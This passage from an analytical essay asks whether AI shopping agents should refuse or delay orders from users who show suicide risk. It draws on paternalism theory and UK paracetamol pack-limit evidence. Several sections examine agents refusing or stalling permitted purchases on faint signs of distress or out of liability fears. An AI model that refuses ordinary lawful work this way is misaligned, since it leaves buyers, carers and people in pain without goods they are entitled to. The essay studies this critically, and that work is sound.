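These studies are reasonable evidence that people hold back when they fear consequences, but weak evidence of how much people would hold back from a purchasing agent. A soldier who reports suicidal thoughts may be risking a career, whereas the user in the example risks a late delivery. The students were answering a hypothetical question, and none of the three studies involved a purchase.

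Some people at risk also want what they say to have consequences, provided that they choose those consequences. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity, told NPR that members of its peer-support groups had taken part in focus groups and wanted to be able to name a trusted contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But these members already talked to others about suicidal thoughts. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, expected people who had never told anyone to be more reluctant, partly because people who are seriously considering suicide often believe that they are a burden. Consent in advance therefore probably protects candour best among people who already talk about their suicidal thoughts.

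Keeping the rule secret would avoid the problem only until a user worked out why an order had stalled and told others. The developer also couldn't ask for explicit consent while keeping the rule secret.

### Liability and defensive replies

In their Techdirt article, Miers and Yeh mainly criticise California's law, which requires companies whose chatbots discuss mental health to have a protocol for preventing suicidal ideation, and exposes them to liability if someone later links a conversation to harm. They argue that because a company can't predict which conversation that will be, it will choose the response that is easiest to defend, either giving out a crisis number at the first hint of sadness or ending the conversation. Such responses, they argue, can cause shame or frustration, especially in people who already know that crisis lines exist. They propose a liability shield modelled on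 Section 230, so that trying to build something better would not itself be grounds for a lawsuit.

A defensive purchasing agent might refuse to buy medicines for anyone who had ever mentioned a bad week, which would burden many people for little benefit. Its developer might instead cut the shopping tool off from conversations, but the agent would then lose its only advantage over a shop.

This prediction about incentives is plausible, but the article does not compare chatbots' replies before and after California's law. The prediction also fits some kinds of liability better than others. A company that may have to pay whenever a sad conversation precedes a death has a strong incentive to overreact. A company liable only for ignoring a plain statement of suicidal intent followed by a worrying order would have much less reason to react to ordinary gloom. Complete immunity would remove the financial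 pressure to deal with even the plain cases.

### Limiting the product for every buyer

A limit on the product avoids most of these difficulties. Nobody has to infer, store or disclose how the buyer feels, and buyers lose nothing by confiding. The limit also covers people who confide in no one. Techdirt reports that around half of people who died by suicide had told a doctor in their last weeks that they had no suicidal intent, and a system that relies on signs of distress would presumably miss many of them. The same limit applies whether the purchase is made by a person, an agent or a standing order. Legislators also have to debate it in public, whereas a developer can change an agent's instructions without telling anyone.

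Washington's Tyler's Law applies this approach to the chemical at issue in *Scott*. The House passed it 91 to 4 and the Senate 49 to 0. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it (Washington State House Democrats, *Governor Signs Tyler's Law to Restrict Lethal Substance Sales*), and it took effect immediately. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1209* (2025), only businesses that need the concentrated product may buy it. A business must give its employer identification number, and the seller must verify both the number and the need. Ticking a box or just stating the intended use does not count as verification. The seller must keep a record of each sale for three years. The penalty is $10,000 for a first violation and up to $1 million for later ones, and both the state and aggrieved individuals can sue.

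The law does require sellers to collect information, but that information concerns a firm's tax number and what the firm does. The duties apply to online retailers, third-party sellers and "all others involved in the distribution" of the product. It is uncertain whether those words cover a developer whose agent places an order, but a cautious developer would assume that they might.

Washington was the fourth state to limit sales of the chemical, after California, Colorado and New York, according to The Spokesman-Review. Companies can also act without a law. Amazon restricted the concentrated product to business customers in 2022 and stopped selling it altogether in November 2025, Halverson reported. A developer could likewise prevent its agent from buying the product for anyone.

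A federal ban is close but does not appear to be law. The House of Representatives passed its bill, H.R. 1442, by 378 votes to 42 on 29 April 2025 (Congressional Record, *Youth Poisoning Protection Act*, 2025), and the Senate passed a separate bill, S. 289, on 3 August 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Youth Poisoning Protection Act* (2026) would make consumer products containing a high concentration of the chemical "banned hazardous" products, starting 90 days after enactment. It would not affect commercial or industrial uses.

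Three days after the Senate vote, Stine (2026), in *AFSP Statement on Congressional Passage of the Youth Poisoning Protection Act*, published by the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, which campaigned for the ban, congratulated Congress on passing the Act and urged the President to sign it. This seems to have been premature, because the House and Senate had passed separate bills, and both chambers must pass the same bill before it can go to the President. OurCongress' *Youth Poisoning Protection Act*, a page that tracks S. 289, lists the bill's latest action as "Held at the desk", meaning the House had received it but not yet voted on it. There is no sign of a later House vote or a signature, so the ban appears not to be in force as of early December 2026.

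### Goods with an ordinary use

*Duckworth-Led Bipartisan Legislation to Prevent Youth Suicide Passes Senate* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026) emphasises that the concentrated form of this chemical has no recognised household or consumer use. The case for a ban depends on this fact, which is true of few other products, because it means a ban has almost no effect on ordinary shoppers. Household medicines do have everyday uses, and the Senate's bill exempts anything legally defined as a drug, medical device, cosmetic or food.

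A universal rule for goods like these has to be milder, such as a pack-size limit or a delay, and it burdens every buyer. Suppose that one order in 100,000 for a particular medicine is connected with suicidal intent, and that agents hold every order for it until morning. For each person the delay might help, 99,999 others would wait. Many would hardly notice, but the delay would matter to a parent ordering the medicine for a feverish child at midnight.

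Stricter universal limits can also require records. An agent can enforce a cap on a single purchase by checking the basket, but to enforce a monthly cap it has to remember what the user bought before. Under the 2024 European ruling, a history of pharmacy orders is health data, so the shopping service would hold health data even if it recorded no guess about the user's suicide risk.

A limit that applies to everyone is least satisfying when a user explicitly tells the agent that they intend to die, then orders a permitted quantity in the same conversation. Under the limit alone, the agent would place the order. Privacy offers little reason to ignore the statement, because the user has just made it to the same agent. An argument for filling the order would have to rest instead on what an adult is entitled to decide.

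## The paternalism objection and the case for filling an adult's order

People who would fill the order argue that a competent adult is buying lawful goods with their own money, and that a shop would sell them without asking why. The agent works for that adult. If it refuses the order for the user's own good, it acts as a guardian, and the user can no longer rely on it. On this view, the agent may offer support but should then place the order.

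Developers accept part of this objection. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* gives the company's internal motto as "Treat our adult users like adults", which it explains as extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm. That condition leaves room for refusals. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, and Lawfare lists autonomy and harm prevention among the values that Claude must weigh against each other. An objector would still complain that users can't know beforehand which lawful purchases an agent will make if it judges each order individually.

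### Mill's unsafe bridge

The objection goes back to John Stuart Mill, who held that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel them. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* separates this claim from Mill's less controversial one, that preventing harm to others is sometimes a sufficient reason. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill imagines someone about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time for a warning, anyone may seize the person and turn them back. Mill argues that this does not really infringe the person's liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the person does not desire to fall into the river.

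Mill argues that if the bridge is only risky, the person alone can judge whether crossing is worth it, so others should warn them and let them go on. He makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

Mill's bridge example fits accidents better than suicide. A warning tells the walker something they didn't know, but a user thinking about suicide may already know that the goods are dangerous. Mill's exceptions are therefore more relevant than the example, and a suicidal crisis often seems to be one of the states they cover.

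Mill also thought that restricting the sale of poisons infringed the liberty of the buyer, not the seller. He accepted warning labels but opposed requiring a medical certificate for every sale, because that would make poisons expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. He objected to limiting the number of beer-houses, since it inconvenienced everybody because of the few who would drink too much. By that standard, an overnight delay for every buyer is also wrong. Few countries now follow Mill this far, and most adults accept that some medicines need a prescription.

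### Feinberg's test of voluntariness

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, turned Mill's exceptions into a test. A choice is fully voluntary if the person makes it with all the relevant facts and without coercion or compulsion. Voluntariness is a matter of degree, and misinformation, excitement, alcohol and immature or impaired reasoning all reduce it. Feinberg would let the state stop people from harming themselves only when the choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or when the state has to step in temporarily to find out whether it is.

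He called this "weak" paternalism. Philosophers now usually call it soft paternalism, which means interfering with a choice only when it may not be informed, competent or settled. Hard paternalism overrides a choice for the person's own good even when it is informed, competent and settled. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism in the criminal law. According to Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he held that harm to oneself from a sufficiently voluntary choice is never a good reason for a criminal ban.

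Feinberg applies the test to a patient who asks for a drug that the doctor considers harmful. A patient who wrongly believes the drug is safe needs protection from ignorance. A patient who wants the drug because it is harmful has made such an odd choice that others may presume it isn't fully voluntary, though evidence could overturn the presumption. A patient who accepts the harm for the sake of a pleasure is a harder case, and Feinberg would usually leave that decision to the patient. He says explicitly that others must always presume a wish for suicide is nonvoluntary until somebody shows otherwise, which he thinks is possible in some cases. An inquiry should establish whether the choice is really the person's own rather than whether it is wise.

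Feinberg adds that a drunk or distraught person should still be free to walk home along a safe road. Doubt about someone's state of mind justifies interference only if what they are about to do is also dangerous. A user who has just described despair should therefore be able to order dinner or a birthday card without interference.

### What would put an order in doubt, and for how long

A user who plainly says they intend to die, then orders something they could use to do it, meets both parts of the test. Signs that the user is drunk, panicking or ambivalent also count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on suicide notes that suicidal people are often ambivalent and that the impulse often passes by itself. The remark about hopelessness in the household medicines example is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that the user is in danger or that the order is related to how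 they feel. A psychiatric diagnosis is weaker still because, as the same entry points out, mental illness does not make someone irrational or incompetent to decide.

Soft paternalism justifies waiting only for as long as it takes to find out whether the person's choice is voluntary. Feinberg imagined an official tribunal that would hear evidence, but an agent has little more than the conversation. If the user makes an ambiguous remark, this suggests that the agent should pause just long enough to ask directly how they are and whether the remark is connected to the order. Holding the order overnight requires a further premise, that a crisis would probably have eased by morning, and the evidence for that comes from people who have survived attempts. A hold amounts to hard paternalism if the agent asks nothing, puts the user in touch with nobody and sets no end date, because the agent isn't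 trying to find out whether the choice is voluntary.

Once a user has plainly stated an intent to die by suicide, the presumption that the choice isn't voluntary still holds the next morning. Feinberg would want evidence to overturn it, and a chat with a shopping assistant is a poor way to gather any. The agent therefore has good reason to keep declining to buy the item while encouraging the user to contact someone who can help.

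Defenders of intervention also argue that delaying someone who is thinking clearly is a less serious mistake than letting someone who is confused die, because the first person can recover from the delay, while death is irreversible. The Stanford entry calls this the "err on the side of life" approach. The argument is strong for a short pause but much weaker for a permanent restriction, because the harm from the delay keeps growing while the chance of learning anything new does not.

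Soft paternalism can also be stretched to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism, as the legal scholar Thaddeus Pope argues Feinberg himself did. Developers could easily do the same, since almost no late-night order from an unhappy person is perfectly voluntary. Feinberg acknowledged that most other human choices aren't either. To stay within soft paternalism, a developer would have to specify what would raise doubt about whether an order is voluntary and what would settle that doubt in the user's favour.

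### A considered wish to die

Even if it were certain that the user had a stable, informed wish to die, philosophers would disagree about whether the user had a right to act on it.

Kant denied that a person may choose to end their own life. He held that a person's rational will is the source of all moral duty, so destroying it for some other purpose treats one's own humanity as a mere means. Others deny it because they consider human life sacred, whatever value the person places on it. Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, describes a related position in which the right to life, like a child's right to schooling, is a benefit that the holder is not free to give up.

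Among the defenders, the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz held that others may never interfere. Hume argued that suicide need not breach any duty to God, society or oneself, and that the natural fear of death ensures people deliberate carefully first. That empirical claim is doubtful, since the Stanford entry reports that the final decision is often impulsive. Feinberg thought it reasonably plausible that the right to life includes discretion over whether to go on living, so that others may interfere only to check that a choice is voluntary. He was writing mainly about euthanasia at a patient's considered request, and he added that most people in normal circumstances have a duty to stay alive because others rely on them. If so, the paternalism objection is usually wrong to assume that the decision is the adult's business alone.

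Some philosophers take a position between these camps and say that the choice can be rational under certain conditions. Margaret Battin's conditions include a realistic view of the world and adequate information. Richard Brandt wrote that a person has to compare the possible future courses of their life, and warned that depression distorts this comparison by focusing attention on present suffering and skewing estimates of what is likely. Someone in a crisis would struggle to notice that distortion alone.

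An agent's developer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because a right to noninterference is different from a right to assistance. If Szasz was right, others must not stop a person from acting, but it doesn't follow that anyone has to supply the means. A right to assistance would need a separate argument, and people who claim one usually have doctors and safeguards in mind. Arnet (2022), a philosopher writing for the Prindle Institute, suggests that one "relatively radical" option is to treat suicide as a regulated right, with medical and mental-health care and an approval process. When he wrote, ten US states allowed medical aid in dying, and only for terminally ill people with six months or less to live. Neither his option nor these laws would have a shopping assistant make the decision at checkout. Some disability-rights campaigners oppose even these laws, fearing that discrimination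 and poor care will push people into choosing death.

The right-to-die argument therefore gives little support for filling an order after the user has plainly stated an intent to die by suicide. The paternalism objection is much stronger when the user has not said this and the agent is guessing.

### Who bears the burden of a wrong guess

Michael Cholbi, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, attacks the idea that anyone who wants to prevent a suicide starts with the burden of proof in their favour. In the Blog of the APA's *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (2025), he grants that paternalism could be justified in principle but argues that much suicide prevention fails at least one of three practical tests:

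- The person must be likely to attempt suicide. Known risk factors are common, and most people who have them never do.
- The measure must work, and work better than one the person agrees to. Cholbi cites an analysis of more than 1,100 trials in which the most widely used treatments did not significantly reduce attempts or deaths.
- The measure must make the person's life better overall. Involuntary time in hospital can cost people work and relationships and leave them traumatised.

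The first test is a serious problem for an agent that acts on a user's low mood or medical history, but less of one when the user has just stated an intention. The trials studied treatments such as medication and talking therapy, so they provide little evidence about whether making a method harder to reach prevents deaths. A night's delay is also not comparable to a stay in hospital. But Cholbi concludes that people should prefer measures the person consents to, and that applies to software as well as to clinics.

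Chronic pain shows why an agent would often guess wrong. It is one of the risk factors Cholbi lists, but also one of the most common reasons to buy pain relief. A user who says the pain is wearing them down gives the agent both a reason to worry and an innocent explanation for the order, and if the agent refuses, the user stays in pain.

Ni Dhalaigh, Kabir and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 27 studies of suicide among people with cancer, warn that restricting cancer-related or psychiatric medicines could increase pain, anxiety and depression or reduce autonomy, and so might raise the risk of suicide. They raise this concern in their discussion, but the studies did not measure it, and it applies more to treatment than to ordinary household goods. They also regard means restriction as one of the most effective ways to prevent suicide. Still, the case for holding back relied on the assumption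 that a refusal does little harm to an ordinary buyer, which is false for somebody in severe pain.

An agent could also easily misread carers. A woman looking after her father might tell an assistant that she can't go on like this, then order his medicines. If the agent mistook her exhaustion for suicidal intent and refused the order, her father could go without them. Asking her who the order is for would be far better than refusing it, though some carers would resent even that.

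People with a psychiatric history could receive worse service every week. Someone who uses an assistant to prepare for therapy sessions may face questions and delays that a neighbour with the same shopping list does not. Each delay might be trivial, but together they would show a person who has been well for years that the software still treats them as a patient because they were open about an illness.

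### Whether declining an order is the same as preventing it

The usual reply to the objection is that an agent that declines an order doesn't stop the user from acting, because the user can still buy the goods elsewhere. Mill's principles give this some support. He allows people to respond to conduct they dislike with advice, persuasion and "avoidance", and a shopkeeper who declines a sale isn't physically restraining the buyer, as a police officer at a bridge might.

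The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it reduces the expected benefit of refusing along with the harm. The earlier calculation used p for the probability that an order is connected with suicidal intent. Let e be the chance that a refusal really leaves the user without the goods during the period that matters. Suppose that going without costs an ordinary buyer 1 unit of harm, that keeping the goods from someone at risk does 1,000 units of good, and that the annoyance of a refusal costs an ordinary buyer 0.05 units whether or not they shop elsewhere. Refusing is then worthwhile when:

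p × e × 1,000 > (1 − p) × (e + 0.05)

With these invented values, if p is 1%, about one refusal in 180 has to be effective for refusing to be worthwhile. If p is 0.2%, one in 20 does. If p is 0.1%, refusing is never worthwhile, however effective it is. A defender of refusals therefore can't assume a high e when counting the lives saved and a low e when counting the burden on everyone else. In this example, a refusal that rarely works can still be justified when the signs of distress are strong, but one based on faint signs has to work fairly often.

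At present e is probably low for most people, who do little of their shopping through an assistant. If two or three agents with similar rules handled most household shopping, e would rise for everybody, and declining an order would become hard to distinguish from preventing the purchase. Refusals might then save more lives, but they would also work like a ban imposed by a few companies on their own. Developers in that position would owe users more than a shopkeeper does, including a published rule and a quick way to get a person to correct a mistake.

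### Asking in advance to be slowed down

Much of the paternalism objection no longer applies if the user asked for the delay, as with the opt-in overnight hold modelled on Trusted Contact. Cholbi argues in *Kantian paternalism and suicide intervention* that when a person actually consents to an intervention, it is in an important sense not interference.

The person consented in March but wants the goods in May, and Cholbi's own theory makes it hard to rely on the earlier consent. He allows interference without consent only when distorted reasoning is leading people away from the ends they have at the time, and he rejects appeals to a "real" past self whose wishes should prevail. On that view, the March instruction can't simply overrule what the user wants in May. It is still good evidence of what the user cares about and how their thinking changes in a crisis, since few people know these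 things better than the user.

Another worry comes from Mill, who held that a contract to sell oneself into slavery is void because a person cannot use their freedom to give up all future freedom. Feinberg shows why a short hold is different. He imagines a man who locks himself in a room, throws away the key and arranges to see somebody at nine each morning. If the man changes his mind at ten, he must wait 23 hours. He has given up his liberty for a while but kept his right to it, which the slave has not.

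An overnight hold works like the locked room. Letting the user cancel it instantly during a crisis would defeat its purpose, but the user should be able to end the arrangement after a fixed wait. A hold that the user could never remove would be closer to Mill's slavery contract.

Users can consent to a delay only for themselves. A parent who set up a delay in March may need medicine for a feverish child in May, and the child never agreed to wait. The arrangement would need an exception for urgent needs, or at least a clear explanation at the start that users should keep another way to meet them.

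### Buyers under 18

The objection concerns competent adults, so most of it does not apply to minors. Mill's first exception is for children, and Feinberg counts immature reasoning as one factor that makes a choice less voluntary. Arnet, who takes the arguments for a right to die seriously, writes that almost everyone would see the suicide of a 16-year-old who had bought the means online only as a tragedy. OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers but does not say it does so for adults.

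A refusal also tends to burden a teenager less than an adult, because a parent can usually buy what the household needs. That isn't true of a 16-year-old who looks after a disabled parent, or of one who is afraid of the adults at home. An agent that declines their order should still help them find a pharmacist or another adult they trust.

In practice, it is hard to know who is a minor. ChatGPT Wallet is for adults, but a teenager might use a parent's account. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, the company relies on age prediction to decide whether a user gets the adult or the teenage version of ChatGPT. If the software mistakes a child for an adult, the child gets an adult's freedom to buy. Adults also need an easy way to prove their age when the software treats them as children.

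## Do smaller packs reduce deaths and injuries?

A pack-size limit avoids most of the objections to refusing one person's order, but it burdens every buyer, so it is worth having only if it prevents deaths or injuries. The best-studied example is a British law of September 1998, which reduced the pack sizes of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) and aspirin that shops could sell without a prescription. Deaths fell afterwards, but researchers disagree about how much of the fall the law caused.

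### The British rules

*Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed, 2007) describes the limits on paracetamol sales. Pharmacies could sell packs of up to 32 tablets, and other shops, such as supermarkets, packs of up to 16. The law also capped the total in a single purchase at a much higher number, but at the same time the government agreed a voluntary limit of 32 tablets per purchase with drug companies and retailers.

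The change was larger for pharmacies. *UK legislation on analgesic packs* (Hawton, Simkin and colleagues, 2004) reports that pharmacies previously had no limit, while other shops were allowed packs of 24.

The law grew partly out of interviews with people who had survived an overdose. Many of them described an impulsive act with tablets that were already in the house, according to Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013) in *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*. The main aim was therefore to reduce the amount that households kept. The law also covered aspirin so that people would not use that instead.

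REF's *Paracetamol Self-Poisoning*, a case study of the research behind the law, adds that smaller packs should reduce household stocks even if people shop more often. A family that uses tablets at a steady rate and buys a new pack whenever the old one runs out has, on average, half a pack at home. Halving the pack size halves that average, even though the family buys as many tablets over the year.

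Sales figures are consistent with this. Hawton and colleagues found that the average paracetamol pack shrank by almost a third between 1996–7 and 1998–9, while total sales rose from 520 million tablets in 1996–7 to 580 million in 2001–2. But total sales would be the same if families had started keeping two small packs instead of one large one, and the researchers had not measured how much people kept at home.

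### How an interrupted time series works

Britain introduced the limits everywhere at once, so researchers could not compare households that had the law with households that didn't. They used an interrupted time series instead. This means plotting deaths over time, fitting one straight line to the years before the law and another to the years after it, and checking whether the second line starts lower or slopes differently. In symbols:

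deaths at time t = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × L + β₃ × s + error

Here t is the time since the study period began, L is 0 before the law and 1 after it, and s is the time since the law began. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the law, β₂ is the immediate change when the law takes effect, and β₃ is the change in slope afterwards. Neighbouring years tend to resemble each other, which can make a result look more or less certain than it is, so researchers also correct for this.

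This is better than comparing average deaths before and after the law, because deaths that were already falling would have a lower average afterward even if the law did nothing. The method can't rule out some other change at about the same time, so researchers look for one by examining causes of death that the law should not have affected.

### The dispute over the first six years

Morgan and colleagues applied this method to deaths in England and Wales from 1993 to 2004. Deaths from poisoning involving paracetamol fell by 27%, from an average of 212 a year in the six years before the law to 154 a year in the six years after it. The death rate had peaked at 8.8 per million people in 1997, and they estimated that it dropped by 2.69 per million when the law took effect (p = 0.003). They found no clear change in the slope of the trend.

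The researchers then compared paracetamol deaths with four other groups: deaths involving aspirin, antidepressants, or medicines that combine paracetamol with another drug, and suicides by methods other than drug poisoning. For each year, they divided each group's death rate by the paracetamol death rate. If the law had reduced paracetamol deaths in particular, these ratios should have jumped in 1999.

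The ratios for aspirin and antidepressants did not clearly jump. Morgan and colleagues found little evidence that the law had made paracetamol deaths fall faster than other deaths, which were falling anyway.

That conclusion goes further than their results. The ratio for suicides that did not involve drugs jumped (p = 0.025), which they attribute to the fall in paracetamol deaths. The ratio for combination medicines also jumped (p = 0.012), although deaths from those medicines fell faster in later years. These two comparisons suggest that paracetamol deaths dropped more sharply than the deaths they were compared with when the law took effect, while the other two suggest a general decline in drug poisoning.

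The same journal published a reply, Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*. They offered a different explanation for each comparison:

- Aspirin: the law restricted aspirin too, so a similar fall is what one would expect if it worked.
- Antidepressants: doctors were changing which ones they prescribed, which could have reduced deaths by itself.
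- Combination medicines: people often take more than one product, and death records can confuse a combination medicine with ordinary paracetamol, in either direction.
- Other suicides: changes to car design had made one method less dangerous during the same years.

They also noted that not finding a statistically clear difference does not prove there is none. They thought the law probably helped, but much less than people had hoped, perhaps because shops did not always follow it. They cited a London study from three years after the law, in which 46% of patients had bought paracetamol in ways that went against the spirit of the law.

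Their answer on aspirin is convincing, because the law covers aspirin too, so aspirin can't show what would have happened without the law. Their answer on antidepressants is weaker. Prescribing habits changed over a decade, which would explain a gradual decline better than a sudden drop at about the same time as the one for paracetamol.

### The follow-up to 2009

Keith Hawton's group at Oxford had already estimated, in a 2004 study, that the law prevented 199 deaths in three years, 118 involving paracetamol and 81 involving aspirin and related drugs. Poisoning deaths as a whole also dropped suddenly, but the drop was much smaller.

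*Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2013) is the longer follow-up. It counts fewer deaths per year than Morgan's study because its main analysis includes only deaths from paracetamol alone, with or without alcohol, that a coroner had recorded as suicide or as undetermined. The researchers compared deaths in the 45 quarters after the law with the number expected if the trend from the 23 quarters before it had continued. They found about 17 fewer deaths per quarter than expected (95% confidence interval 9 to 25), or 765 fewer over eleven and a quarter years, a reduction of 43%.

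*Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a later review by Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), cites the 43% fall alongside a drop from 149 deaths in 1997 to 69 in 2009, which is a fall of 54%. Both figures come from the Oxford study, but they compare different things. The review also calculates its own ratio.

| What is compared | With what | Fall |
|---|---|---|
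| Deaths recorded in 2009 | Deaths recorded in 1997 | 54% |
| Typical level after the law | The earlier trend, extended past 1998 | 43% |
| Typical level after the law | The level just before the law, held constant | 35% |
| Rate five years after the law | Rate one year before it (Lim and colleagues' ratio) | 40% |

If 17 deaths are 43% of the expected number, the researchers expected about 40 deaths per quarter, or 160 a year, and their model's estimate of the actual level was about 90 a year. Deaths kept falling after the law, so the 69 in 2009 were well below the typical level for the period. The expected 160 is slightly above the 149 in 1997 because the earlier trend was rising. This slightly increases the 43%, but the unusually low final year increases the 54% much more.

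The 43% figure better summarizes the whole period, but it assumes that a rising trend would have continued for eleven years. The 35% figure is safer to quote because it does not need that assumption. Both figures include the effects of the law and of anything else that reduced paracetamol deaths after 1998.

Hawton and colleagues tested for a wider decline, and their results answer much of Morgan's objection. Deaths from other drugs fell by 25% over the same period but without a sudden drop in 1998, and taking them into account hardly changed the paracetamol result. Suicides by all methods also declined.

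Manufacturers began changing their packs in January 1998, nine months before the law took effect, so the researchers also reran the analysis from that month. Deaths were still significantly lower afterwards, but the step disappeared. Smaller packs may have reached shops and homes gradually, so that deaths fell gradually too, or deaths may have started to fall for some other reason. The step in September 1998 is some of the best evidence that the law itself made a difference, but it depends on the starting date the researchers choose.

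It would also help if a separate team repeated the analysis. David Gunnell co-wrote both the 2007 reply and the 2013 study, and one of his co-authors on the latter worked for Britain's medicines regulator, whose predecessor had recommended the law. These links, which are disclosed in the study, don't make its numbers wrong.

### Liver injury and hospital visits

Paracetamol poisoning can damage the liver, so liver unit admissions and transplants are another measure of harm. In the 2004 study, admissions to six liver units for paracetamol poisoning fell from an average of 349 a year before the law to 230 a year after it, and transplants fell by about a third.

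The results of the longer follow-up are less clear. Registrations for a transplant fell by 61% compared with the earlier trend, but the fall was not statistically significant when the researchers assumed that registrations would otherwise have stayed level. The number of transplants did not fall significantly.

Later publications have misreported what the 61% refers to. Gunnell and colleagues apply it to transplants in their report's summary, but to transplant registrations in its detailed results. *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses* (Ali, Radley and De Paoli, 2025) applies it to deaths and transplants.

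The number of people who took an overdose hardly changed in the long run. Hospital visits for paracetamol overdoses fell by 15% in the first year after the law, according to the 2004 study, but not in later years. In Oxford they averaged 567 a year from 1993 to 1998 and 602 a year from 1999 to 2009. However, large overdoses of paracetamol and aspirin-type drugs became less common, and large paracetamol overdoses were down by 20% in the second and third years.

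Therefore, if the law saved lives, it probably did so by reducing the size of overdoses rather than their number. That fits the law's purpose, because a smaller pack may leave less medication within reach during a crisis, even though it doesn't relieve distress.

*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) is an umbrella review, or a review of other reviews, that covers 20 reviews and 179 separate studies. On paracetamol pack sizes, it reports that hospital admissions fell by 11% to 31% in five of six studies, while the findings on deaths were mixed.

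Both findings come mainly from a single 2005 review of 12 British studies. Many of those studies followed patients for only a year or two, so the fall in admissions may be the same short-lived drop that the Oxford group saw. The review also appeared eight years before the long follow-up on deaths, and Steeg and colleagues note that later research did link the limits to fewer deaths.

Twelve of the 20 reviews, including the one from 2005, received a quality rating of "critically low". The rating comes from a checklist of the reviewers' methods, and two serious lapses are enough for a review to receive it. The most common lapses were not registering a plan in advance and not listing every rejected study. In 2005 the usual public register for such plans did not yet exist. The rating is a good reason not to rely on the exact percentages, but it does not mean that the underlying studies were wrong.

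### Scotland, Ireland and Australia

Scotland adopted the same limits at the same time as England and Wales, but with worse results. In *Legislation Restricting Paracetamol Sales and Patterns of Self-Harm and Death*, Bateman and Gorman found that the law had reduced neither deaths nor the share of overdoses that involved paracetamol. The proportion of in-hospital deaths attributed to paracetamol rose by about a third.

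Paracetamol's share of poisoning cases in Scotland could have grown even if the number of paracetamol cases stayed level, because poisoning cases as a whole were falling. Most of the Scottish deaths linked to paracetamol involved a combination medicine that needed a prescription, so a limit on shop sales could not have prevented them. Scotland is also much smaller than England, so a modest benefit would be harder to detect. Still, none of this is evidence that the law worked in Scotland.

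Ali and colleagues found that Scotland still averaged about 5,800 hospital admissions a year for paracetamol overdoses, intentional and accidental, between 2010 and 2021. Their data begin twelve years after the law, so they can't show whether admissions would have been higher without it.

From October 2001, Ireland set stricter limits than Britain, allowing at most 24 tablets per pack in pharmacies and 12 in other shops, and only one pack per transaction. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol in the United Kingdom* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2011) examined whether smaller packs led to smaller overdoses by comparing 4,858 non-fatal overdoses at six English hospitals with 3,509 at hospitals across Ireland, all between 2002 and 2007.

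Overall, the overdoses were about the same size in both countries. Pack size seemed to have some influence, because the amounts people took clustered around their own country's limits. But people in Ireland had typically taken more packs, which cancelled out the difference in pack size.

Hawton and colleagues suggest that Irish shops may have followed the rules less closely, and test purchases in Dublin showed that many were not keeping to the limit. People who had taken small overdoses may also have been missing from the Irish figures, because many patients in Ireland had to pay to visit an emergency department and some may have stayed at home. The study did not cover deaths, as nobody had published Irish figures for deaths involving paracetamol. It suggests that a stricter legal limit may achieve little more than a looser one, but it does not show that the Irish law failed.

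Australia reduced its paracetamol pack sizes in 2025. *Paracetamol poisoning‐related hospital admissions and deaths in Australia, 2004–2017* reports that, in the decade to 2016–17, admissions for paracetamol poisoning rose by 3.8% a year and cases of liver injury by 7.7% a year, with no trend in deaths.

Anyone judging the new limits will have to allow for that growth. If admissions would otherwise have kept rising by 3.8% a year, five years of level admissions would leave them 17% lower than expected. The 43% figure for England and Wales comes from the same kind of calculation, and both depend heavily on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

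*A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, a study of hospital records in New South Wales, supports the smaller packs as a way to limit impulsive overdoses. It found that repeat self-poisoning was common. It concludes that the smaller packs are unlikely to prevent this and recommends better care after the first overdose.

### How many overdoses begin with a purchase

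A limit on new purchases can't directly affect tablets already in the house. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* (Brand, Bale and colleagues, 2024) reports on an eight-month period in 2022 when staff at one large hospital asked 127 consecutive patients who had taken a paracetamol overdose where the tablets had come from.

| Source of the tablets | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Already at home | 98 | 77% |
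| Bought for the overdose | 22 | 17% |
| Both | 7 | 6% |

Refusing the purchase could therefore have affected at most 23% of these overdoses. Because there were so few patients, the true share at similar hospitals could plausibly be from about 16% to 31%.

Overdoses tended to be more serious when patients had bought tablets for the purpose. These patients scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent and took about twice as many tablets as those who used what was at home. Of the patients who had bought at least some of their tablets, 71% needed an antidote, compared with 43% of the others. On those figures, buyers made up about a third of the patients who needed the antidote, but only 23% of all patients. A limit on purchases may therefore matter more for severe injuries than for overdoses overall.

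The patients were not typical of people who die by suicide. All had reached hospital, 86% were female and almost half were aged 12 to 16. In an earlier study at the same hospital, which included only larger overdoses, 53% of patients had used tablets from home.

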